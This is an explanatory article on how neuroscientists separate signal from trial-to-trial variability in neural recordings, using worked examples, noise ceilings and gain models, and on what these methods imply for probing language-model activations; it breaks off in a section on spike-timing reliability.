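# Signal and trial-to-trial variability in neural populations, and what the methods teach about interpreting AI models

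## Repeated trials, population activity and model activations: the basic terms

A neuron in the brain does not respond in the same way each time an animal sees the same thing. Suppose an experimenter shows a mouse one photograph fifty times while recording a single neuron in the visual cortex, the region that processes input from the eyes. The neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes, and it may fire four on the first showing, nine on the second and six on the third. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* uses a public dataset of such recordings from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. Mice saw 118 natural scenes 50 times each, for a quarter of a second at a time, giving 5,900 presentations in total.

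Neuroscientists disagree about why the counts differ. Ecker and Tolias (2014), in *Is there signal in the noise?*, ask whether the differences are noise from random features of the brain's machinery or meaningful signals that researchers do not yet understand. Neuroscientists currently give three answers. The first is that the differences are random noise, which an experimenter should remove by averaging over many presentations. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* describes this as the conventional treatment. The second is that they reflect something the experimenter did not measure, such as the animal's movements, its arousal or changes in brain state. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, attribute a significant fraction of the differences to changes in brain state. The third is that they come from the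 brain's own inference. On this view, the brain has to estimate what is in the world from ambiguous evidence, and its activity fluctuates in a way that represents how uncertain the estimate is.

Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work with data of a similar shape. Each input produces long lists of numbers inside the model, and researchers try to work out from them what the model represents. Many of their tools closely resemble ones used in neuroscience, where researchers have learned over decades of debate how such tools can mislead. Which of those lessons hold for a language model depends on what the tools measure, which a few definitions can make precise.

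### Spike counts, signal and the Fano factor

A trial is one presentation of a stimulus, with the response recorded. The simplest record of the response is the spike count, the number of spikes in a fixed window of time, such as the quarter of a second for which a picture is on the screen. If r is the count on one trial and s is the stimulus, then

r = f(s) + ε.

Here f(s) is the signal, the part of the response that is the same on every repeat. It equals the average count over an unlimited number of repeats, so a few dozen repeats give only an estimate. The remainder, ε, is the trial-to-trial variability. Plotting f(s) against the stimulus, such as the angle of a striped pattern, gives the neuron's tuning curve, which often peaks at one preferred stimulus.

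The split into f and ε is purely arithmetic, so ε includes everything that varies between repeats, even brain events that matter a great deal to the animal. Many papers call ε "noise", but the word does not have to imply randomness. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2020), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, use it in what they call a procedural way, so that a response is noisy if it varies between trials of an identical stimulus. The variation may come from chance in the neuron's chemistry or from deterministic activity unrelated to the stimulus.

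Variability across trials can be measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the spike counts from their mean. Neurons that fire more also tend to vary more, so neuroscientists usually divide the variance by the mean to get the Fano factor. The reference value is 1, the Fano factor of a Poisson process, a model in which a neuron's probability of firing at each instant does not depend on its earlier spikes. A neuron that fires more regularly than this has a Fano factor below 1. Values above 1 are called overdispersion. *Continuous partitioning of neuronal variability* (Rupasinghe, Charles and Pillow, 2026) reports that overdispersion is common in the brain.

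A Fano factor does not identify the cause of the variability it measures. Rupasinghe, Charles and Pillow list half a dozen proposed sources, including unreliable transmission between neurons, noisy sense organs, and the dynamics of networks with feedback between neurons. The value also depends on the length of the window in which spikes are counted. If the window is so short that it rarely contains a spike and never contains more than one, the variance of the count nearly equals its mean. The Fano factor is then close to 1 for nearly any neuron, so two published values are comparable only if their windows have similar lengths.

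### Two neurons, two pictures, four repeats

With two neurons, we can also ask whether they vary together. In the example below, an experimenter records both neurons at once and shows each of two pictures four times. The counts are invented to keep the sums easy.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Mean | Variance | Fano factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A, neuron 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
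| Picture A, neuron 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Picture B, neuron 1 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Picture B, neuron 2 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |

(The variances divide the summed squares by 4. Researchers who want to estimate the variance of all possible trials from these few would divide by 3, and would get somewhat larger values.)

Each neuron's mean responses to the two pictures are two points on its tuning curve. Both neurons fire twice as much on average for picture B as for picture A. The correlation between their mean responses across pictures is the signal correlation, and here it is +1. With only two pictures, it must be +1 or −1 unless one neuron has the same mean for both, because two points always lie on a line. Real studies therefore use many stimuli.

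The noise correlation measures how two neurons' responses to the same picture vary together around their averages. For picture A, subtracting the mean of 5 from neuron 1's counts leaves −3, 1, −1 and 3, and subtracting the mean of 4 from neuron 2's leaves −1, 3, −3 and 1. The product of the two differences is 3 on every trial, so the average product, called the covariance, is also 3. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances, which is 5, gives a noise correlation of 0.6. For picture B, the covariance is 6 and the divisor is 10, so the noise correlation is again 0.6. When one of these neurons fires more than usual for a given picture, the other tends to do so too. Real values are mostly much smaller, and Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke give about 0.1 as typical of neurons in the cortex and the retina.

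Skipping the subtraction would mix the two kinds of correlation. Across all eight trials, the correlation between the neurons is 0.76, partly because they share variability and partly because they prefer the same picture. Pooling the trials also raises neuron 1's Fano factor from 1 for each picture to 1.83, because the difference between its responses to the two pictures counts as variability. *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task* therefore sorts its trials into nine stimulus conditions before computing any Fano factor.

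Signal and noise correlation can also vary separately in practice. *Learning-associated flexibility of cortical taste coding is impaired in Shank3 knockout mice* compares ordinary mice with mice that lack the gene *Shank3*. It averages each neuron's response over trials, subtracts that average from each trial, and correlates the averages and the remainders separately. The signal correlations did not differ between the groups, but the noise correlations were higher in the mice without the gene.

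A noise correlation can be measured only in neurons recorded at the same time. If neuron 2's second and third counts for picture A were swapped, so that they ran 3, 1, 7, 5, its mean would still be 4 and its variance 5, but its noise correlation with neuron 1 would drop from 0.6 to 0. An experimenter who had recorded the two neurons on different days could not tell these cases apart.

What counts as variability also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If a camera had shown the mouse running on trials 2 and 4 of picture A and sitting still on trials 1 and 3, running and sitting still could be treated as separate conditions. The two neurons would average 3 and 2 spikes when the mouse is still and 7 and 6 when it runs. The variance within each condition would be 1 for both neurons, down from 5 across all four trials. Four fifths of the variance would now be classed as signal, although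 the spike counts are the same. Anyone who looks at the four counts first can find a split that does this, so the evidence for running has to come from the camera, not the neurons.

### Responses as points in a space

Most questions about populations are easier to see in a plot than in a table. With neuron 1's count on one axis and neuron 2's on the other, each trial is a point, and the first showing of picture A is at (2, 3). The four repeats of picture A form a small cloud around (5, 4), and the repeats of picture B form another around (10, 8). A plot of a thousand neurons would need a thousand axes, which nobody can draw, but each trial is still a point, and repeats still form a cloud whose centre is the signal.

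The shape of a cloud depends on the variances and covariances, which researchers collect in a square table called the covariance matrix, written Σ. If the neurons varied independently and equally, the cloud would be round. In the example, the noise correlation stretches the cloud for picture A, so the variance is 8 along the diagonal on which both neurons rise together and 2 at right angles to it. A thousand neurons have 1,000 variances and 499,500 covariances, so describing the shape of a large population's cloud takes far more data than locating its centre.

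In *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, Averbeck, Latham and Pouget draw such clouds as ellipses and use their overlap to explain why variability matters. A response that falls where two ellipses overlap could have come from either stimulus, so no rule for guessing the stimulus from the response can be right every time.

A rule like this, fitted by an experimenter, is called a decoder. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's count by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If both neurons in the table have a weight of 1, the decoder adds their counts. The threshold here is 13.5, halfway between the average totals for the two pictures, and the decoder reads any total above it as picture B. The totals are 5, 13, 5 and 13 for picture A and 26, 18, 18 and 10 for picture B, so the decoder gets seven of the eight trials right and misses only the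 last one. A decoder that uses only neuron 1, with a threshold halfway between that neuron's two means, gets six right. A fair test would use new trials, because these eight also set the thresholds. In the drawing, the decoder is a straight line that separates the clouds as well as possible. With more neurons, the line becomes a flat boundary in a higher-dimensional space.

The covariance directly affects the decoder's performance. If the neurons varied independently, the variance of their total for picture A would be 5 + 5 = 10. The shared variation adds twice the covariance, which raises the variance to 16. A decoder that used the difference between the neurons would cancel the shared variation and reduce the variance to 4. But the difference also carries little information about which picture was on the screen, since its average is 1 for picture A and 2 for picture B.

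A decoder is the experimenter's tool for extracting information from neural activity. The readout is what later stages of the brain take from the same activity, and it may weight the neurons differently than the decoder does or ignore some of them.

### The activations of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the text, it computes a vector, an ordered list of often thousands of numbers, and then revises it in a series of steps called layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, usually only earlier ones, and the second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received. Leaving out a rescaling step, the equation in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,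 2026) is h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ, where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the contributions of attention and the perceptron. The vector after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, a way of describing the model that later papers credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. The activation of a layer is the vector it computes for a given input, and a researcher with access to the model can store every number in it.

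A probe is a decoder for these vectors. The researcher runs many texts with known labels through the model, such as sentences with a singular or plural subject, and stores the activation h at one layer. The probe consists of weights w and a constant b, fitted so that w·h + b predicts the label, with the same weighted sum and threshold as in the two-neuron example. Researchers often fit a separate probe at each layer to see where a property becomes available. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) does this for small models at successive points in their training, and finds that the probes' accuracy levels off by the middle layer. Barez and colleagues date the method's heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether probes could recover grammatical categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

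Researchers use weighted sums in models for much the same reason as in brains. Barez and colleagues report that a single artificial neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated, so researchers have turned from single units to directions in the space of activations. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) also borrows neuroscience's methods for studying how population activity changes over time, and follows the units of the residual stream from layer to layer. A language model's activations can be drawn in the same way as a brain's, with one axis per unit and one point per input. Unlike repeated trials in a brain, running the same text through a model again gives almost exactly the same point, so the clouds of points to which researchers fit their probes usually consist of different texts that share a label, and their spread reflects how those texts differ.

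## How signal and variability are estimated from repeated trials

Measuring the signal exactly would take unlimited repeats, and experiments include relatively few. The Allen Institute's mouse recordings include 50 showings of each picture, which is a large number for this kind of experiment, while the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large public collection of human brain scans, includes at most three. Researchers have to estimate both the signal and the variability from the same few trials, so an error in one estimate carries over into the other.

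### What averaging leaves behind

The usual estimate of the signal is the average over T trials, which equals f(s) plus the average of T values of ε. When the trials are independent, averaging divides the variance of ε by T, which shrinks it but never removes it. Across a set of stimuli, then,

variance of the averages = signal variance + noise variance / T.

The signal variance is how much f(s) differs from stimulus to stimulus, and the noise variance is the trial-to-trial variance for a single stimulus.

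If a neuron has a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 16, and is recorded for four trials per stimulus, its trial averages have a variance of 4 + 16/4 = 8, half of which is noise. Even a model that predicts f(s) exactly would not correlate perfectly with these averages. The remaining noise is unrelated to the prediction, so the covariance between the prediction and the averages is 4, and the correlation is 4/√(4 × 8) = √0.5, or about 0.71. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) gives its general form as √(signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / T)), where T is the number of trials per stimulus. In this example, 16 trials would raise the ceiling to 0.89, and reaching 0.95 would take about 37. A model that correlates with the four-trial averages at 0.6 has reached 85% of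 the four-trial ceiling.

The variance of the averages is easy to compute from the data, as *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* explains, but the signal variance has to be estimated indirectly. One way is to take the variance of single trials around their own averages, divide it by T, and subtract the result from the variance of the averages, which gives 8 − 4 = 4. Another is to split the trials in half and compare the averages of the two halves. In the example, each two-trial average has a variance of 4 + 8 = 12, and the two averages have a covariance of 4, so they correlate at r = 1/3. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), then gives the reliability of the full four-trial average, which is 0.5. The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability, again 0.71.

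Researchers often treat the reliability as the highest correlation a model can reach, when that limit is the reliability's square root. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* warns that the reliability has the form of a correlation but is the largest share of the variance that a model can explain. If the reliability is 0.5, someone who makes this mistake would call a model with a correlation of 0.5 perfect, though it explains only a quarter of the variance of the averages and a model could explain half. The paper's survey of the literature suggests that this mistaken reading is the most common one.

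Both ways of estimating the ceiling assume that the signal is the same on every repeat. This assumption can fail if a picture has become familiar by its second showing, or if the "repeats" are single viewings by different people. Maier and colleagues show with algebra and simulated recordings that the estimated ceiling is then too low, by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/T. Noise that carries over from one trial to the next, such as a slow drift in the equipment, makes the estimate too high, because the calculation counts it as signal. Estimates for neurons with weak signals also tend to be too high when there are few stimuli, because researchers set negative variances to zero but keep the ones that are too large by chance. When the estimated ceiling may be too low, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score as a range from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated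 ceiling, capped at 1.

### Covariance between independent repeats

Multiplying responses from separate repeats avoids the leftover noise. Let r₁ = f(s) + ε₁ and r₂ = f(s) + ε₂ be the responses to stimulus s on two trials. Their covariance across stimuli is the variance of f(s) plus three terms that contain noise. These terms are zero on average if the noise on each trial is unrelated to the signal and to the noise on the other trial. In the example, the covariance is 4 on average whether r₁ and r₂ are single trials or averages of a hundred trials, though averaging makes the estimate less variable. With a small sample of stimuli, the estimate can be negative, although the true variance cannot be.

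The same calculation works for pairs of neurons, where averaging is a particular problem. It divides the noise variances and the noise covariance by the same T, so the correlation within the remaining noise does not shrink. The two neurons in the earlier table had noise variances of 5 and a noise covariance of 3 for picture A. In averages of four trials these become 1.25 and 0.75, and the correlation is still 0.6. Kay, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*, simulated two neurons with correlated noise and no signal correlation. The neurons' average responses to nine stimuli showed a spurious correlation that was strong with four trials per stimulus and still visible with 40. Pairing neuron 1's response on one trial with neuron 2's response on another would remove this correlation, apart from sampling error.

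Errors of this kind affect principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to describe the responses of a whole population. PCA finds the direction along which the responses vary most, then the next at right angles to the first, and so on. The list of variances along these directions, the eigenspectrum, shows how many dimensions the responses occupy. For example, a population might have a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 16 along one direction, and no signal and a noise variance of 30 along another. Averaging two trials halves the noise variance, so the total variances are 12 and 15, and ordinary PCA would put the noise-only direction first.

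Cross-validated PCA corrects the variances. As Kay and colleagues describe it, the researcher splits each stimulus's trials into halves, finds the components in one half, projects both halves onto them, and takes the covariance between the two sets of projections. In the example, this covariance would be about 0 for the first component and 4 for the second. But the components still come from noisy data, and where noise has tilted them away from the true signal directions, the signal variance can spread over more components than it should. In Kay and colleagues' simulations, cross-validated PCA and plain averaging gave the most biased estimates of dimensionality, even with many stimuli. MEME, which fits a curve of an assumed shape to the eigenspectrum, was the most accurate, but the main simulations used data with exactly that shape.

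### Modelling signal and noise together

Kay and colleagues propose generative modelling of signal and noise, a method that estimates the full covariance matrix of each. They treat every response as the sum of two independent draws, one from the distribution of noiseless responses across stimuli and the other from a noise distribution with a mean of zero and the same covariance for every stimulus. Neither distribution has to be bell-shaped. Under this model, the averages of T trials have the covariance matrix Σ_signal + Σ_noise/T, which is the earlier equation with matrices in place of single variances.

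To estimate the noise, the algorithm computes the covariance of single trials around their mean for each stimulus, dividing by T − 1, and averages these matrices over stimuli to get Σ_noise. It then computes the covariance of the trial averages across stimuli and subtracts Σ_noise/T to get Σ_signal. With little data, the subtraction can produce a negative variance along some direction. In that case, the algorithm substitutes the nearest valid covariance matrix, revises the noise estimate to match, and repeats until both estimates stabilize. It also shrinks the covariances between neurons towards zero, using held-out data to choose the amount. This shrinkage adds some bias but makes the estimates less erratic.

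Kay and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true answer. Without shrinkage, it did about as well as the covariance between split halves. With shrinkage, it did as well or better, and the gains came mostly when data were scarce. When the simulation had 50 stimuli, adding trials eventually stopped improving the estimate of the signal covariance, because 50 stimuli provide only 50 samples of the signal. When it had five trials per stimulus, adding stimuli kept bringing the estimate closer to the truth. A researcher who wants to estimate the signal covariance should therefore show more stimuli, and one who wants to estimate a neuron's response to a particular stimulus should repeat that stimulus more often.

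They then applied the method to the Natural Scenes Dataset, which was collected with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a technique that tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. One participant saw 10,000 images three times each, and they analyzed the responses at 330 points in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. As a control, they shuffled the responses across all images and trials, which removed any real differences between images. The estimated signal covariance fell almost to zero, while the covariance of the trial averages still showed the structure of the noise.

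The correction greatly changes the apparent dimensionality, which Kay and colleagues measure as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. Picture A's cloud in the earlier example, with variances of 8 and 2, has about 1.5 dimensions by this measure. In the face area of the eight participants, the dimensionality was between 2 and 4 for the signal, between 9 and 18 for the noise, and between 4 and 10 for the trial averages. A researcher who analysed only the averages would have reported roughly twice as many dimensions as the signal has.

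The shuffled data show that the method does not create signal where there is none, but not that it finds the right signal. To test that, Kay and colleagues compared participants. Head movements should be unrelated between participants, so a better estimate of the signal should agree better between them. All eight had seen the same 515 images three times. Their responses along the first signal component agreed substantially better when the component came from the new method than from ordinary PCA on trial averages.

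The method's noise estimate does not separate variability in the brain from scanner noise, heartbeat and head motion. The method also assumes that the noise does not depend on the signal, which Kay and colleagues accept is false for spike counts, whose variance rises with their mean.

### Gain models of spike counts

In *Partitioning neuronal variability* (2014), Goris, Movshon and Simoncelli proposed a model of spike counts that includes this dependence. Let μ be a neuron's expected count for a stimulus. On each trial, a random gain g multiplies μ. The gain has mean 1 and variance σ², and does not depend on the stimulus. Given g, the count follows a Poisson distribution, so its mean and variance are both gμ.

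The total variance is the sum of two parts. The first is the Poisson variance averaged over all values of the gain, which is μ. The second comes from the movement of the mean gμ from trial to trial, and since μ is fixed, its variance is σ²μ². So

variance = μ + σ²μ², and Fano factor = 1 + σ²μ.

With a mean spike count of μ = 10 and a gain variance of σ² = 0.1, the spike-count variance is μ + σ²μ² = 10 + 10 = 20, so the Fano factor is 2. For a weak stimulus with μ = 1, the same gain variance gives a Fano factor of 1.1. A neuron can therefore look nearly Poisson for one stimulus and strongly overdispersed for another without a change in its gain fluctuations.

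In this model the gain keeps one value for the whole trial. Doubling the counting window would then double μ, and with it the excess of the Fano factor over 1. If the gain instead changed very quickly, its ups and downs would cancel within a long window and the Fano factor would level off. Recorded neurons match neither pattern well, and Rupasinghe and colleagues let the gain vary continuously within the trial. They model its logarithm as a Gaussian process, a random curve defined by how strongly its values at any two moments correlate. Three fitted numbers describe that correlation: the size of the fluctuations, their timescale, and how the correlation tails off at long delays. The Fano factor for a window of length Δ is then

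FF(Δ) = 1 + Δλ̄(κ(Δ) − 1),

where λ̄ is the mean firing rate, so that Δλ̄ is the expected count. The term κ(Δ) − 1 is the variance of the gain after averaging over the window, relative to its squared mean. The formula is the same as the 2014 one, except that σ² now shrinks as the window gets longer.

Rupasinghe and colleagues fitted the model to recordings from macaque monkeys at four stages of the visual system: 48 neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, 376 in the primary visual cortex (V1), 167 in the next area, V2, and 127 in MT, an area sensitive to motion. The monkeys watched drifting striped patterns for a second at a time, with at least five repeats of each. In all four areas, the continuous model predicted held-out spikes better than versions with a fixed or a rapidly changing gain. From LGN to V1, and again from V1 to V2,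 the gain fluctuations grew and the stimulus-driven part of the response varied less. The timescale of the gain fluctuations lengthened at every step up to MT. Within each area, neurons with a weaker stimulus-driven part tended to have larger gain fluctuations. In a separate set of 654 V1 neurons, the gain varied less across trials while a pattern was on the screen than just before it appeared.

These results depend on whether the fit separated the gain from the stimulus. Some V1 neurons fire in rhythm with the stripes as they drift past, and a poor fit could count that rhythm as gain. A reviewer of the paper asked to see the inferred gain averaged over trials, which should be flat if the gain is unrelated to the stimulus. Rupasinghe and colleagues added this average for one example neuron, and it was roughly flat. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the fits for the other neurons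 also separated the two.

Even if the variance could be separated cleanly into a "gain" term and a "Poisson" term, the cause of each would remain unknown. A good fit does not show that anything in the brain multiplies the neuron's input. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, measured the voltage inside neurons and found that it varied little from trial to trial. The firing rate varied far more, because a neuron fires only when its voltage passes a threshold. Carandini shows that the threshold alone can turn small, constant noise in the input into a variance that grows with the mean. Fitting a gain model to the resulting spikes could therefore produce a fluctuating gain even if the neuron has only a fixed threshold.

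Other ways of dividing up the variance also fit the data. *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability* (Lin, Okun and colleagues, 2015) describes neurons in the visual cortex with a gain that scales every neuron's response to the stimulus and an offset that adds different amounts to different neurons. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists reports of tuning curves whose peak shifts or width changes. A model with only gain and Poisson terms has to assign all such changes to one of those two terms.

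The Poisson term can also mask gain fluctuations, because the model cannot represent a neuron that fires more regularly than a Poisson process. Suppose that at a fixed gain a neuron's variance is half its mean. With a mean of 10 and a gain variance of 0.05, the neuron's firing at fixed gain contributes a variance of 5, and the gain fluctuations contribute another 0.05 × 10² = 5. The total variance is then 10, which gives a Fano factor of 1, so fitting the gain model would give an estimated gain variance of zero.

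Researchers do infer causes from statistical estimates of variability. *Dopamine influences attentional rate modulation in Macaque posterior parietal cortex* estimates gain variance from the spread of spike counts and attributes the gain fluctuations to internal factors such as arousal and attention. This explanation may be right, but confirming it would require measuring arousal or movement separately from the spike counts.

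### Single-trial models and shuffled trials

When an animal moves freely, no two trials may be alike, so researchers have little to average. Single-trial latent variable models use the other neurons in the recording in place of other trials. A latent variable is an unmeasured quantity that researchers infer from its effect on many neurons at once. Combining many neurons reduces the relative size of the Poisson noise. A neuron that should fire 10 spikes has a Poisson standard deviation of about 3.2, or 32% of its mean. A gain with a variance of 0.1 also has a standard deviation of 32%, so researchers can learn little about the gain from one neuron's count on one trial. A hundred such neurons with the same gain should fire 1,000 spikes together, with a Poisson standard deviation of 32, or about 3%, so their total shows clearly whether the gain was high or low on that trial.

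This reasoning works only if the neurons share a gain. *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations* argues that this is likely because wakefulness, expectation and signals from other brain areas could affect many neurons together. *Targeted V1 comodulation supports task-adaptive sensory decisions* fits a shared-gain model to V1 activity. The model estimates each neuron's response to the stimulus in successive 50-millisecond bins, along with a few shared signals that multiply all the neurons' responses, by an amount that differs between neurons. It treats the remaining variability as independent Poisson noise. Other models assume that firing rates change smoothly over time, or that similar conditions produce similar responses.

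These assumptions substitute for repeated trials and are hard to check without them. A fluctuation that affects only one neuron is counted as Poisson noise. If each stimulus appears only once, an error in the neurons' assumed response to it can be mistaken for a change in the shared gain.

With enough repeats, researchers can test how much a result depends on shared variability by removing it. Trial shuffling reorders the trials of each stimulus separately for each neuron. Like the swap of two counts in the earlier table, this leaves each neuron's tuning curve and Fano factor unchanged but removes the noise correlation on average. Neuron 2's four counts for picture A have 24 possible orders, and the covariance with neuron 1, which was 3 in the original data, averages 0 over all of them. A single reordering can give a covariance anywhere from −5 to 5, so researchers shuffle many times. They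 can then compare a decoder's results, or the linear Fisher information, between the original and shuffled data.

Kay and colleagues used a different control, mixing responses across images, which also destroys tuning. Shuffling within a stimulus removes every kind of shared variability at once, including common input from other neurons, changes in arousal and slow drift in the recording equipment, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

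### Measurement noise in comparisons of brains and models

Many studies measure how closely an artificial network's activations match brain recordings, and noise in the recordings makes the match look worse than it is. If two sets of measurements have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, the observed correlation between them is the true correlation multiplied by √(ρ₁ρ₂), a formula that *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses for language models. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, the network's units have a reliability of 1 because the same image always produces the same activations, so the multiplier is the square root of the brain's reliability, which is again the noise ceiling. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) makes this kind of correction for noise in mouse neurons by repeatedly splitting 50 trials into two sets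 of 25.

The correction's accuracy depends on the reliability estimate. With three showings of each image, *Category selectivity* computes three estimates and keeps the highest, to offset the downward bias from so few repeats. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which would make the correction too small. Maier and colleagues recommend taking the highest of several ceiling estimates, but add that the choice should be based on separate validation data.

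Both sides of a comparison can be noisy when the repeats come from language models. *The Illusion of Robustness* ran each question 20 times with irrelevant text added and 20 times without it, and measured how much the text changed the results on each question. For all eight models, these changes had a reliability of at least 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Noise could therefore reduce a correlation between two models by a quarter at most. The actual correlations were near zero, so the text must have disrupted different questions in different models. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) treats independent training runs as the repeats and estimates a noise ceiling of about 0.9 for predicting which problems a model will get better at.

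A brain and a network have no matching units, so comparing whole populations requires a further step. For each pair of stimuli, researchers multiply each neuron's two responses and average the products across neurons, which gives a table with one row and one column per stimulus. They can then compare the tables of any two systems that received the same stimuli. The popular score centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the overlap between two such tables relative to their overall size. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies the distance between the tables instead.

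Noise biases these scores because some of the products multiply a response by itself. If a neuron's signal is 2 and its noise variance is 16, the square of a single response averages 4 + 16 = 20, while the product of responses from two separate trials averages 4. Xiong and colleagues build an estimator that leaves out the self-products and prove that it is unbiased. If the noise is independent across neurons, one showing of each stimulus is enough. If the noise is correlated, as it often is in the brain, two neurons share noise on the same trial, so an unbiased estimate needs two showings. Many large datasets have only one, although the resulting bias may be negligible where the correlations are weak.

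Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. Their distance avoids this problem by not dividing by overall size. It therefore treats two systems with the same pattern of responses but different response strengths as different, which some researchers would consider a defect.

Repeating stimuli also leaves less recording time for new ones, and using too few stimuli or neurons adds its own error. Xiong and colleagues show that the variance of their estimate of similarity between systems falls at least as fast as 1/M + 1/N, where M is the number of stimuli and N is the number of neurons from each system. Adding more stimuli cannot make up for recording too few neurons. They checked this on four image-recognition networks and on recordings from three visual areas in each of two macaques. With similar numbers of images and neurons, they ranked the systems by similarity about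 as well as, or better than, with roughly ten times as many of one and somewhat fewer of the other.

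## The view that variability is noise to be averaged away

An experimenter can average a neuron's response over fifty showings of a picture, but an animal usually has to act after seeing something once. On the conventional view, trial-to-trial variability is noise for the animal as well as for the experimenter, and the brain reduces it by averaging over many neurons with similar tuning instead of over many trials. The neurophysiologists Michael Shadlen and William Newsome defended this view in the 1990s, arguing that the noise is an unavoidable result of how cortical neurons combine their inputs.

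### Near-Poisson spike counts

Tolhurst, Movshon and Thompson (1981) found that the variance of a visual neuron's response increases with its size. Tolhurst, Movshon and Dean (1983), in *The statistical reliability of signals in single neurons*, extended this work in cats and monkeys. Shadlen and Newsome (1998), in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*, sum up the 1983 paper and eight others with the rule of thumb that the variance of the spike count is about 1.5 times its mean, which makes cortical neurons somewhat more variable than a Poisson process. *Coding strategies in monkey V1 and inferior temporal cortices* reports a similar relation between variance and mean in the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to complex objects and lies several stages after V1.

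The Fano factor is similar across areas. It should rise from one area to the next if each stage of processing added its own noise, and fall if each stage removed noise from its input. Shadlen and Newsome therefore wanted a mechanism that would keep it roughly constant.

Shadlen and Newsome illustrate the variability with a neuron in the motion area MT of a monkey that saw the same two seconds of moving dots 210 times. The neuron's firing rate rose and fell between about 15 and 220 spikes per second, in the same pattern on every trial, and could change within 10 milliseconds. But the individual spikes came at different moments on different trials, and the variance of the spike count was about 1.3 times its mean. They therefore treat the changing rate as the signal and the exact time of each spike as noise.

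### Balanced excitation and inhibition

It is not obvious why a neuron that adds up many inputs should fire irregularly. *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization* (Shadlen and Newsome, 1994) compares such a neuron to a Geiger counter that clicks only after every 40 radioactive decays. The decays are random, but the time 40 of them take has a standard deviation of only 1/√40, or about 16%, of its mean, so the clicks are nearly regular.

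A cortical neuron also seems to receive far too much input. It has between 3,000 and 10,000 synapses, the contacts through which other neurons affect it. About 85% of them are excitatory, meaning they push its voltage towards the firing threshold. Some 10 to 40 excitatory spikes within 10 to 20 milliseconds should be enough to make it fire. Because neighbouring neurons respond to the same things, hundreds of inputs are probably active together, so the neuron should fire at its maximum rate whenever its preferred stimulus appears. But real neurons respond in a graded way, from 0 to about 200 spikes per second.

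Shadlen and Newsome's solution is that inhibition, which pushes the voltage away from threshold, rises in step with excitation. They simulated a neuron with 300 excitatory and 300 inhibitory inputs, each firing randomly at 50 spikes per second. Every excitatory spike moves the neuron one step towards a threshold 15 steps away, and every inhibitory spike moves it one step back, though not far below its resting level. The accumulated steps decay over about 20 milliseconds. About 300 spikes of each kind arrive in that time, and each total has a standard deviation of about 17, or 6% of its mean. The difference between the totals averages zero, but its standard deviation is about 24 steps, more than the distance to threshold. The neuron therefore fires whenever chance puts excitation far enough ahead. Without inhibition, it would respond to the excitatory total, which hardly varies. In that case,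 Shadlen and Newsome had to raise the threshold to 150 steps to keep the firing rate down, and the spikes came at nearly regular intervals.

The balanced neuron fired at about the average rate of its inputs, with a Fano factor of about 0.75. It still fired irregularly when Shadlen and Newsome made the inputs much more regular, so the irregularity did not come simply from randomness in the inputs.

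Softky and Koch offered a rival explanation, that neurons detect coincidences and fire only when many input spikes arrive within about a millisecond. The timing of irregular spikes could then carry detailed information. Shadlen and Newsome rejected this because a neuron's voltage takes 8 to 20 milliseconds to decay, far too long to separate coincidences from other input. But a more realistic version of their own model, with electrical conductances in place of steps, needed conductances about eight times larger than experimenters had measured. They suspected that the measurements were too low and the model's values too high, but did not resolve the discrepancy.

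### Reliable neurons and unreliable synapses

The main experimental objection comes from Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*. Working with slices of rat cortex, they blocked the synapses with drugs and injected current directly into single neurons. When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the standard deviation of spike times across trials grew from 0.6 milliseconds for the first spike to 31 milliseconds for the last. They then injected a current that fluctuated like natural synaptic input, with the same fluctuations on every trial. In the most reliable recordings from each cell, nearly all the spikes occurred at the same times on every trial, to within about a millisecond.

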